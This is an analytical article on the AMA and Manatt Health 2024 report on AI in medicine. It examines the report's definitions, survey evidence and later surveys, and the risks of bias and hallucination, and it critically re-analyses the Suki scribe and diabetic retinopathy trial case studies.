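# The AMA and Manatt Health report on augmented intelligence in health care (2024)

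## What the report is and how it was made

*Future of Health: The Emerging Landscape of Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* is a 28-page guide to artificial intelligence (AI) for doctors in the United States. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the consultancy Manatt Health wrote it and released it in early 2024. It covers the tasks doctors use AI for, the risks of the tools, the unsettled state of law and payment, and the questions a practice should settle before adopting one.

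AI had been used in medicine for decades before the report. The early programs, from the middle of the 20th century, followed rules that people wrote by hand. Models that predict outcomes from patient data became common about fifty years later. Interest among doctors rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In June 2023 the AMA's delegates asked for a study of how such systems would affect the profession, according to *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024), a paper by the AMA's board of trustees.

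Another board paper, the AMA's *Encouraging Collaboration Between Physicians and Industry in AI Development* (2024), dates the report's release to February 2024. Manatt's *Future Of Health* (2024), a short notice for the firm's readers, appeared on the legal site Mondaq on March 7, which suggests the report came out near the end of February.

The AMA is the largest organization of US physicians, with 272,000 members according to HealthExec's *8 nonclinical AI applications on which physicians are especially keen*, a trade-press item on the report. It lobbies for doctors in Congress and the states and maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set US practices use to report and bill their services. Manatt Health combines the lawyers of Manatt, Phelps & Phillips with a consulting subsidiary and works for clients across the health industry. Its summary of the report, *AI Issues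 for Physicians*, is labeled "attorney advertising". So both publishers have a stake in the subject, the AMA because it is concerned with doctors' liability and pay, and Manatt because it advises organizations that adopt AI. The project team had two people from Manatt and three from the AMA. They list degrees in public health, business, law and other fields, but none in medicine.

The AMA addresses the report to "physicians interested in exploring the potential of AI in health care" and assumes no technical knowledge. The report opens with definitions and a glossary, followed by tables of uses by specialty, a chapter on risks, a checklist in four phases, two case studies and a list of the AMA's plans. The checklist suits a hospital or a large group better than a small office, since the AMA and Manatt expect technology staff, informatics specialists and administrators to work through it with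 doctors.

### "Augmented" and "artificial"

The AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", a term it adopted in 2018 with its first policy on the subject. *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the trustees' reasoning from May of that year. They defined artificial intelligence as computational methods that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. In health care, they preferred a term that describes the "enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making" when a clinician works with those methods.

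In that first sense, the term describes a doctor and software working as a pair. When the AMA announced the policy, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said the pair can deliver care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone". That is an empirical claim that can fail, because a doctor who overrules a correct output or accepts a wrong one may do worse than the software would have done. The report's glossary lists this problem as "reliance bias", which means that people rely on a model too much or too little.

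By 2024 the meaning had shifted. The glossary defines augmented intelligence as "computational methods and systems that enhance human capabilities and decision-making", so the term now covers only the software. A diagram uses it where "artificial intelligence" usually appears, as the name for the whole field that includes machine learning. The AMA gives a third definition in the trustees' paper on collaboration with industry, from the same year, calling augmented intelligence "a subsection of artificial intelligence" that depends on machine learning. That definition would exclude the hand-written rule systems with which the report begins its history.

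The term "augmented intelligence" is best read as describing how the AMA wants doctors to use these tools rather than a kind of software, because the same model can advise a doctor in one clinic and make decisions without a doctor in another. One of the report's two case studies covers a system that makes a diagnosis without a specialist reading the images, and there the AMA and Manatt go back to writing "artificial intelligence".

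Delegates at the AMA's June 2024 meeting considered a resolution to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term but postponed the decision, according to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*. The association still uses the term in 2026, on its page *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. The AMA says one aim of the report was a common vocabulary. That work was evidently unfinished in June 2025, when delegates directed the AMA to draw up a list of definitions for key concepts in medical AI, as Robeznieks (2025) reports in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*.

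### Technical terms

Machine learning is software that derives its own rules from data. In supervised learning, developers train it on examples labeled with the right answer, such as X-rays marked "fracture" or "no fracture". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the software looks for groupings. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives for good ones. The report describes reinforcement learning as working on labeled data, which confuses it with supervised learning. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which are layered structures loosely modeled on the brain.

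Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or other content. A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is generative AI that handles text. The report treats language models as a subset of generative AI, while the AMA's *Generative AI in Medicine and Health Care* (2024) equates the two.

A hallucination is false or nonsensical output from a generative model, and it often looks credible. One example in the report is a summary of a patient's history that lists diagnoses the patient never had. The report's glossary entry is too broad to be useful because it could cover any false output from any model. A risk score that turns out wrong is an ordinary prediction error and needs different checks from an invented diagnosis.

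### The policy behind it

The AMA already had positions on most of what the report discusses. Its 2018 policy was mild, committing the association to involve practicing doctors in designing AI, promote tools that developers have validated clinically and checked for bias, support education, and look into legal questions such as liability.

The AMA's 2019 policy went much further and mostly concerned payment and liability. It made payment for clinical AI conditional on clinical validation and high-quality evidence. The AMA opposed any rule by insurers, hospitals or governments that would require doctors to use AI as a condition of payment or licensure, and held that doctors should face no penalty for declining to use it while standards are still changing. The policy placed liability with whoever is best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm. For autonomous systems that screen, diagnose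 or treat, that was the developer, who "must accept this liability" for system failure or misdiagnosis. The AMA also opposed payment for any system whose contracts stop users from disclosing flaws or patient harm.

In November 2023, a few months before the report, the AMA issued a broader set of principles, this time with generative AI in view:

- **Oversight:** the whole of government should take part, with a role for bodies outside it.
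- **Transparency:** the law should, where possible, require developers to reveal how they designed and built a system, including possible sources of inequity.
- **Disclosure:** users should disclose and document AI that directly affects care, access to care, medical decisions, communications or the medical record.
- **Generative AI:** health care organizations should have governance policies in place before they adopt it.
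- **Privacy and security:** developers should design for privacy from the start and protect systems against attack.
- **Bias:** developers and users should look for it and correct it actively.
- **Liability:** the law should limit doctors' liability for using AI and keep to existing approaches to malpractice.
- **Insurers:** automated decisions on coverage and claims should not override clinical judgment or remove human review of individual cases.

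These principles had less standing than the policies of 2018 and 2019, which the House of Delegates had adopted. The AMA's Council on Legislation had drafted the principles and the board had approved them, but the House had not yet voted on them. When the board asked for adoption in June 2024, some delegates objected to the demands for transparency. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician at Cedars Sinai in Los Angeles, asked colleagues how many of them could tell when their electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records, was using algorithms. According to MDedge, Libby argued that doctors cannot disclose what nobody has told them, and that the companies should be responsible for disclosure.

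The objection had some effect. The November 2024 text, again titled *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, limits "disclosure" to AI that directly affects medical decisions and treatment recommendations at the point of care, which leaves out much of what the 2023 principle covered.

Some sentences among the report's findings are policy positions. For example, the report states, without a citation, that clinical experts are "best positioned to determine whether AI applications are high quality". The AMA uses nearly the same words in its case for its 2024 policy. The view may well be right, but neither the survey nor the interviews tested it.

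### The evidence

The AMA and Manatt drew on a survey of physicians, interviews with AI experts, a roundtable of specialty societies and a review of the literature.

Only the survey produced numbers. The AMA ran it in August 2023, according to a later edition of its survey slides (AMA, 2025), and 1,081 physicians took part. With a random sample of that size, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way. The report does not describe how the AMA chose its sample or give the number of doctors who declined to answer, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The survey can show what doctors think of AI and which tools they say they use, but it is not evidence that a tool saves time or improves care.

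The survey's figures also describe individual physicians. Ehrenfeld, by then the AMA's president, cited the report at a conference for the figure that about 40% of US physician *practices* use AI, according to Robeznieks in *AI is already reshaping care. Here's what it means for doctors*. The share of practices could be quite different from the survey's share of physicians, since a large practice employs many physicians.

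Of the twelve prominent people interviewed, five came from hospital systems or units attached to them (Duke, Mayo Clinic, Penn Medicine, the Permanente Federation and Yale New Haven), two from universities, one from the American College of Cardiology and four from companies. The company interviewees were Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft; Tom Lawry, a former Microsoft employee; Daphne Koller, the founder of insitro; and Michael Abramoff, who founded Digital Diagnostics and developed the system in one of the case studies.

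The report does not explain how the AMA and Manatt chose these twelve people, what they asked them or how they combined the answers. It attributes no opinion to any of them by name, and it does not count how many held each view when they disagreed, as they did over how much hallucination a doctor should tolerate. Interviews like these are good for finding out that a use or a worry exists. If a hospital's data chief describes a tool that runs there, the tool is real, but it may be rare elsewhere. Readers need other evidence that a tool works when the person describing it sells it.

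Sixteen representatives of 11 specialty societies took part in the roundtable. One of them, Ami Bhatt of the American College of Cardiology, was also interviewed, so the interviews and roundtable together involved 27 people. The AMA's trustees describe the event as a workshop to "align on key priorities across specialties". A meeting with that purpose can show what the societies were willing to agree on, but it does not provide 16 independent judgments.

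Attendance also shaped the report's table of clinical uses, which covers exactly the ten specialties whose bodies were at the roundtable. Radiology had four of the 16 seats, while psychiatry, general surgery and general internal medicine had none and have no row in the table. Their absence reflects who attended and is not evidence that AI has no uses in those specialties. The table also does not show whether an entry came from an interview or the roundtable, so an entry may rest on one person's remark.

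The literature review is the thinnest of the four. The report lists no databases, search terms or criteria for including studies. The sentence introducing the review cites four sources: the AMA's own survey, a National Academy of Medicine book, the "about" page of the journal *NEJM AI*, and a short 2020 guide for medical professionals. Of the report's 41 notes, 17 cite or describe the AMA survey. Other notes cite solid peer-reviewed studies, particularly on bias, and each of those studies supports its own finding. But readers can't judge the balance of the evidence from this review, because they can't tell which studies the AMA and Manatt left out.

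The contributors include no patient groups, insurers, regulators or nurses' organizations. The gap is clearest with insurers. The AMA had just devoted a principle to the algorithms insurers use to decide claims, but the report mentions those algorithms only once, in a list of policy topics on page 22. It discusses prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor get an insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment, only as paperwork that AI could handle for the practice.

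## Uses and risks of AI according to the physician survey and expert panels

### The 2023 survey

The AMA ran its August 2023 survey online and drew the sample from its Physician Professional Data file, a database of US doctors. The 1,081 respondents were 420 primary care physicians and 661 specialists, according to EMARKETER's *US Physicians Who Think AI Tools Give Them an Advantage to Care* (2023). Neither the report nor the AMA's published slides include a response rate.

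The main question listed 15 tasks for which a practice might use AI and asked doctors which of these uses their practice had adopted. Most respondents (62%) chose none. The most common uses were writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (14%) and documenting billing codes, charts or visits (13%), followed by translation and help with diagnosis (11% each). The 15 percentages add up to 114, which is an average of about 1.1 tasks per respondent, or three among the 38% who chose at least one.

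In the survey, 65% of physicians saw some or a definite advantage in AI for patient care. Opinion was balanced on another question, with 30% more excited than concerned, 29% more concerned than excited, and 41% equally excited and concerned. In the executive summary, the AMA and Manatt add the last two groups together and report that 70% are at least as concerned as they are excited. By the same method, 71% are at least as excited as they are concerned.

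When doctors were asked for AI's biggest area of opportunity, 56% chose automating administrative work. The second most common choice was "augment physician capacity," at 16%. The wording may have steered doctors toward administrative work, because the question, as shown in the AMA's slides (2025), opens by mentioning workforce shortages and burnout. On a question without that opening, slightly more doctors expected AI to help with diagnosis (72%) than with efficiency (69%).

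Doctors' enthusiasm for particular uses of AI is better evidence that they wanted relief from paperwork. In 2023, 54% were enthusiastic about AI for documentation and 48% about AI for prior authorization, compared with 38% about AI to help with diagnosis. Only 7% were using AI for prior authorization.

### What the experts added

The survey could only count tasks that the AMA had thought to list. With the help of the interviews and the roundtable, the AMA and Manatt described a much wider range of uses, which they sort by five capabilities:

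- **Identification** is finding objects or patterns in data, often in images. In the report's example, a tool reviews an X-ray of a painful leg and flags an unrelated nodule for a radiologist.
- **Translation** is turning data into another format or language. A radiologist dictates observations on a breast MRI, and the tool produces a structured summary, a BI-RADS classification and a plain-language version for the patient.
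- **Summarization** is shortening. A patient arrives in the emergency department with a prolonged seizure, and the tool picks out recent medication changes and drugs to avoid from the full record.
- **Prediction** is forecasting from past data, such as the risk that a patient with heart failure will return to the hospital after discharge.
- **Suggestion** is recommending an action. A tool tracks a patient's blood glucose, sends an alert when it drifts and proposes an insulin dose.

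Identification and prediction had been in use for years, while translation and summarization spread with large language models. The categories are a reasonable introduction but a poor guide to risk. BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast finding is. The AMA and Manatt classify a tool that assigns these grades as translation, but assigning a grade requires clinical judgment. Summarizing also requires judgment, because some information must be left out of what the doctor sees.

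A second table lists clinical uses for ten specialties, with one column for current uses and another for uses that are in the future or not yet common. In radiology, software already detects fractures, strokes, brain hemorrhages and lung nodules, sorts scans by urgency and measures the extent of disease. Future or less common uses include inferring a cancer's genetics from its appearance on a scan and automating reports on routine studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 692 AI devices by October 2023, including 531 for radiology, but these figures don't measure how often radiologists use the devices.

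In ophthalmology, current uses of AI include screening retinal images for diabetic eye disease, detecting glaucoma and measuring fluid in retinal scans. The experts expected software to eventually screen for all the common causes of blindness without a doctor's interpretation, and to estimate heart and neurological risk from a photograph of the retina.

The family medicine entries mostly concern contact with patients between visits. Connected devices track blood pressure and alert the care team, chatbots answer basic health questions, and other tools remind patients to take their medication. Later, sensors might detect the start of a disease without the patient doing anything. The table's family medicine row omits diabetic eye screening, although the system in the report's second case study was tested in primary care clinics and is one of the best-studied tools for that setting.

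The non-clinical table has eight groups: access to care, administration and billing, operations, regulatory compliance, patient experience, quality improvement, education, and research. The uses listed include scheduling appointments, predicting which claims an insurer will deny, forecasting equipment failures, and giving trainees feedback on a practice encounter. One research use, predicting protein structure, has little to do with running a medical practice. The AMA and Manatt expect every use in the table to grow over the coming decade but give no figures.

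Neither table shows how common a use is or how well it works. The division between present and future uses is also loose. Chatbots for routine questions count as a present use and drafted replies to patients' messages as a later one, yet the closest items in the survey were at 8% and 5%. The most telling omission from both tables is summarizing medical research for doctors, which was the most common use by 2026.

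### The surveys of 2024 and 2026

The AMA repeated the survey in November 2024 and again between January 15 and February 2, 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports the latest results.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who answered the question on use | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |
| Use cases on the list | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| **Use at least one** | **38%** | **48%** | **72%** |
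| Uncertain what their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

The share of physicians who use AI in their practices nearly doubled, from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the 2026 figure as 81%, more than double that of 2023, as does O'Reilly (2026) in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, an article for the AMA's news service. The 81% is the share with "any awareness or use" of AI, which combines the 72% who use a listed tool with the 9% who are uncertain which tools their practice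 offers. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* correctly reports the trend as 38%, 48% and 72%.

The AMA had made the same mistake a year earlier, when it mattered more. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025), also written for the AMA's news service, reported that use had jumped from 38% to 66%, but the 66% included the 18% who were uncertain. Use of at least one listed tool had risen by ten percentage points, to 48%, so most of the reported jump came from adding an answer option for uncertainty. The 2023 survey had no such option, and many unsure doctors presumably chose "none".

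The AMA acknowledges that even the corrected series is not a strict comparison. The 2026 list added two items, clinical chatbots for patients and simulated patients for training, which could only raise the share of doctors using at least one item. The AMA also included people who had not finished the questionnaire for the first time in 2026. Of that year's 1,692 participants, 350 have no recorded answer to the question on use. If none of them used AI, the share among participants would be 57%, still well above the 48% of 2024, so the rise is real, though its size is uncertain.

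Doctors are often unsure whether they use AI. In the AMA's 2024 survey, only 32% were certain that they used clinical AI tools and 26% were certain that they did not, which leaves about four in ten with some doubt. More than half had some doubt about administrative tools. Part of the increase in reported use since 2023 may therefore come from doctors noticing software that was already there.

Usage logs avoid that problem. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the study, reports that 556,200 of the 952,008 clinicians studied were physicians.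 The logs support the survey's finding that looking up medical knowledge went from a minor use of AI to a leading one.

They cover a single product, however, and three of the study's authors work for its maker, OpenEvidence. The AMA, which publishes *JAMA*, also has a content agreement with the company. O'Reilly notes that OpenEvidence estimates 40% of US doctors use its service every day. That is hard to reconcile with the AMA's survey, in which 39% used AI for research summaries at all. Either the company's estimate was too high or the survey missed some users.

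Physicians' use of AI has probably grown since the AMA's last survey. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November survey by Doximity in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. Doximity offers AI tools to doctors and benefits from the impression that they are widely used.

Doctors' attitudes changed less than their behavior. The share who see an advantage in AI for patient care rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026, and the share who are more excited than concerned about it rose from 30% to 37%. Four in ten are still equally excited and concerned.

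### Bias, explainability, transparency and privacy

The report's main example of bias is an algorithm that selected patients for a care management program, which gives extra help to people with serious health needs. The developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were, and the program favored white patients. The example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues.

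This case does not quite fit the way the AMA and Manatt introduce bias, which is mainly as a problem of prejudiced or unrepresentative training data. An algorithm can predict costs accurately for every group and still be unfair if cost is a poor measure of need. The developers needed to choose a better measure, because more data from Black patients would not have solved the problem. A practice considering such a tool should ask exactly what it predicts.

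The report's other example is pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin. They are less accurate on darker skin, and in one study of intensive care, non-white patients received less supplemental oxygen than white patients. That harm did not require AI, but a model trained on those readings would learn from the same errors.

A company can be fully transparent about an AI model that nobody can explain, because transparency and explainability are different. The AMA and Manatt define explainability as the user's ability to understand how a model got from its inputs to its output. Users can understand this for a small decision tree based on blood tests, but mostly not for a large language model. Transparency is access to facts about the model, such as who made it and which patients' data went into it. It can also mean telling patients that AI played a part in their care.

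In 2023, 78% of surveyed doctors said information on how an AI tool reached its decisions would be useful, the joint highest of 15 items. Information about training data came last, at 62%. But an explanation can sound convincing when the output is wrong, and the training data may show that a tool was never tried on patients like the doctor's own, though the ranking is understandable in a busy clinic.

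The AMA and Manatt warn that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, predates generative AI. They found "few, if any" technical controls that let users decide what happens to the data they enter. AI might also accidentally reveal personal information or identify people in a supposedly anonymous data set. Attackers could corrupt a model by tampering with its training data.

Doctors also remain worried about privacy as AI use grows. In the AMA's 2026 survey, privacy was the only factor on which more doctors expected AI to do harm than good. 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

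The 2026 survey also covered the risk that doctors may lose skills they no longer practice, which the report's chapter on risks leaves out. Seventy percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about this for current students and residents, but only 28% were for themselves. These figures measure concern rather than actual skill loss, but Nonalgorithmic notes that physicians within ten years of graduation, who are still developing their judgment, used OpenEvidence the most relative to their share of the workforce.

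### Hallucinations and omissions

The experts disagreed about whether doctors should use AI tools that hallucinate. Some said a tool must be "resoundingly accurate" and that doctors should not use it if there is any evidence that it hallucinates. Others replied that people make errors too, so developers should reduce hallucinations but doctors should not give up on AI because of them.

The strict view would rule out every current language model, even for tasks where a mistake is easy to catch and does little harm. The tolerant view is more workable, but the comparison with human error is not enough to justify it, because it also matters how often a tool is wrong on a given task, how serious the errors are and whether the doctor will notice them. The AMA and Manatt give no figures on any of these.

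In later research, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical notes that language models wrote in an experiment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained a hallucination and that 44% of those hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care, which is roughly one serious hallucination in every 155 sentences. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%.

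Omissions were also the main problem when models gave medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up sources before answering. The test used 100 real-world types of request in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians made 12,747 annotations judging whether each possible action would help or harm the patient. The recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, according to a summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

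Most systems did better than the "up to" figure, and a doctor may correct harmful advice before it injures a patient. But the result means that the experts' argument should be about omissions, which the report's definition of hallucination does not cover because it includes only false statements. A doctor can check an invented diagnosis against the patient's record, but has nothing to check when the AI leaves out a test. *First, do NOHARM* adds that accurate tools can make this worse, because people who are used to correct answers stop looking for errors.

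Doctors are most likely to notice an omission in a field they know well. On OpenEvidence, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty.

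## The two case studies and how AI services are paid for

The AMA and Manatt present two case studies as "current and effective uses of AI". One covers an AI scribe, software that drafts visit notes, and the other covers a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, or eye damage from diabetes. The scribe study was an uncontrolled product trial that the scribe's maker helped to run. The retinopathy system was tested in a registered trial that its developers designed with advice from the FDA.

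### The Suki study

In 2021 the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) offered primary care clinics a free month with an AI scribe from Suki. The original account is AAFP's *Using an AI Assistant To Reduce Documentation Burden in Family Medicine* (2021), and the AMA and Manatt repeat its main figures. The study involved 132 clinicians in 47 clinics and 18 states, and 60% kept the tool. Those who kept it saved 3.3 hours a week, and their median documentation time per note fell by 72%, compared with 50% among the rest.

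The 60% who had become paying customers were 61 out of 102 people. AAFP left out 15 who wrote fewer than five notes with Suki and 15 whose organizations had not yet decided whether to buy it. The 61 were 46% of all 132 who signed up. The AMA and Manatt describe the 60% as physicians, though about one in five participants was a physician assistant or nurse practitioner.

The 72% figure comes from comparing an estimate with a measurement. Before the trial, each clinician estimated how long an average note took. Afterward, Suki's app logged the time from opening a note to submitting it, and AAFP added 10% for work in the EHR itself. The 10% came from an earlier pilot with ten clinicians and from Suki's other customers, because the pandemic prevented researchers from timing people at work. Any overestimate at the start would count as time saved. If a doctor guessed ten minutes for notes that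 really took seven, and then took 2.8 minutes with Suki, this method would show a 72% saving instead of the true 60%.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate Suki's effect from other changes. For example, Medicare relaxed its documentation rules for office visits on January 1, 2021, which let doctors write shorter notes with or without a scribe.

The 3.3 hours came from a survey that only 40 of the 132 participants completed, and the figure covers only the adopters among them. After the trial, they estimated their documentation time before Suki and with it in the same questionnaire. The median fell from 2.0 to 1.6 hours a day during clinic, from 1.5 to 1.0 hours a day after hours, and from 2.0 to 1.2 hours on weekends. These drops of 20% to 40% are well below 72%. The answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.3 hours for the weekly saving.

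The AAFP does not state who funded the study. Suki provided the free month and offered three more free months and a discount to organizations that stayed. It also recruited some participants through its own sales process and collected the data on note times. The AAFP's press release, *Suki Assistant Significantly Reduces Primary Care Physician Documentation Burden*, gave the 72% figure as the result for participants in general. The release quotes Steven Waldren, the AAFP's chief medical informatics officer, who later took part in the AMA's roundtable.

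The case study also makes the product sound more advanced than it was. The AMA and Manatt describe software that listens to the conversation between doctor and patient, drafts a summary and may order lab tests. AAFP describes a tool that puts the doctor's dictation in the right part of the note, and order entry was one of the features users requested. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, warn against applying evidence from older speech-recognition systems to every scribe built on a large language model. The Suki results are therefore weak evidence about current scribes, even apart from the measurement problems.

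### Randomized trials of AI scribes

Later researchers assigned scribes at random and took note times from computer logs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) divided 238 physicians from 14 specialties into three groups for two months. One group got Nabla's scribe, one got Microsoft's DAX Copilot and one carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, note time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

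Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the average understates the effect in those visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it cut note time in them by roughly a third, still less than half the reduction reported for Suki.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a clearer benefit. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians received a scribe from the company Abridge in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as controls. According to Haimovich and Fazel, the scribe saved 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, of note time per eight-hour day. That is 1.6 hours over the 4.5-day week that AAFP assumed, about half of Suki's 3.3 hours. After-hours work also appeared to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed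 the most extreme 3% of observations. The university's hospital system and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial, and Abridge did not contribute.

The Wisconsin clinicians had agreed in advance to use the scribe, and they used it for a median of 71% of notes. That may explain much of the difference from UCLA.

The largest study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, was not randomized. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five academic centers with more than 6,700 who did not. Haimovich and Fazel report that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, and TechTarget reports a reduction of about 27 minutes for primary care. Most of the adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so they may have differed from the other clinicians in ways that affected the result.

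On this evidence, a primary care practice might hope to save 15 to 30 minutes per clinician per day, but some products may save almost nothing. The savings also depend on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, includes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

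Studies can still produce a figure like Suki's under favorable conditions. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 69% less time on documentation with a scribe, but the visits were simulated. In a real clinic, doctors skip the tool for many visits, and the logs also count time spent correcting its drafts.

AI scribes may improve doctors' well-being more than they save time. At Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, and at UCLA, scores for burnout and task load improved with both products. These results come from questionnaires, and respondents knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for the tool could have influenced their answers. Rebecca Mishuris, a researcher on the five-center study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR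 documentation time* that the time savings are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. AAFP did not report checking the Suki notes for errors.

### The diabetic retinopathy trial

The second case study rests on much stronger evidence. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each patient's retinas, and the system, then called IDx-DR, reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy. Certified photographers separately took wider, stereoscopic images, which three expert readers graded.

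The specialists' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, which made the test harder for the software. The AMA and Manatt write as if both had reviewed the same image. In the case study, they also misread the abbreviation "mtmDR", which stands for "more than mild diabetic retinopathy" and includes swelling of the central retina. A patient the trial counted as negative could still have mild retinopathy.

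The main results included 819 of the 900 patients. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 lacked a complete expert grading, and the software could not get a usable image from 33. The expert readers found disease in 198 of the 819, and the software flagged 173 of them. The software found no disease in 556 of the 621 patients without it.

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, is 173/198, or 87.4%. Specificity, the share of people without it who test negative, is 556/621, or 89.5%. The AMA and Manatt print these counts beside different percentages, 87.2% and 90.7%, without explaining the difference.

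Those percentages come from the trial's statistical model. Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough patients with disease, as their protocol allowed. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 patients, including 218 of the 621 without disease. The researchers expected the extra recruitment to distort specificity, so they estimated what specificity would have been among patients recruited in the ordinary way. This raised the figure from 89.5% to 90.7%. They did not make this correction for sensitivity, and the model changed that result by only 0.2 points.

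The case study describes the system as surpassing goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The trial's estimates exceeded both goals, but the formal test was whether the trial could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%.

The excluded patients make the sensitivity figure somewhat uncertain. If the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Ten of the 33 patients without a usable image had disease. Counting them as missed would give a sensitivity of 83%, though a clinic would presumably send such patients to an eye doctor.

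The case study gives no figure for how likely a positive result is to be correct, which a doctor needs to know to interpret one. In the trial, the software flagged 173 patients with the disease and 65 without it, so 73% of its positive results were correct. That percentage depends on how common the disease is. The second column below applies the published sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

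| | Trial (819 patients) | 1,000 patients, 10% with disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 173 | 87 |
| Diseased but missed | 25 | 13 |
| Not diseased but flagged | 65 | 84 |
| Not diseased and cleared | 556 | 816 |
| **Positive results that are correct** | **73%** | **51%** |
| **Negative results that are correct** | **96%** | **98%** |

The software is as accurate in the second column as in the first, but the second column has more people without the disease to flag by mistake and fewer people with it to find. The disease was unusually common in the trial partly because of the extra recruitment, but even among patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 of 500 had it. A rate of one in ten is more likely where patients are already screened regularly, because earlier tests will have found many of the existing cases.

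False alarms matter less here than in many tests because a positive result leads to an eye examination, not straight to treatment. The software flagged 47 of the 51 patients whose disease threatened their sight. But it detects only diabetic eye disease. In the trial it did not flag six of 11 patients with a sign of possible glaucoma, so a negative result does not replace a full eye examination.

The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether screening saved their sight. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as guidelines recommend, so a test at the doctor's office could plausibly help if patients with positive results then see a specialist.

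The system's maker, IDx, funded the trial. The trial's first author was Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder and one of the report's interviewees. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore. The report's acknowledgments give Abràmoff's position at the company, but the case study does not connect him or the company with the trial. As safeguards against the company's influence, one outside contractor managed the data, another kept the software locked and inaccessible to the company, and the expert readers did not see the software's results.

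### Billing codes and Medicare

The retinopathy test has its own CPT code, 92229. The code lets practices bill for the test, but each insurer decides whether to cover it and how much to pay.

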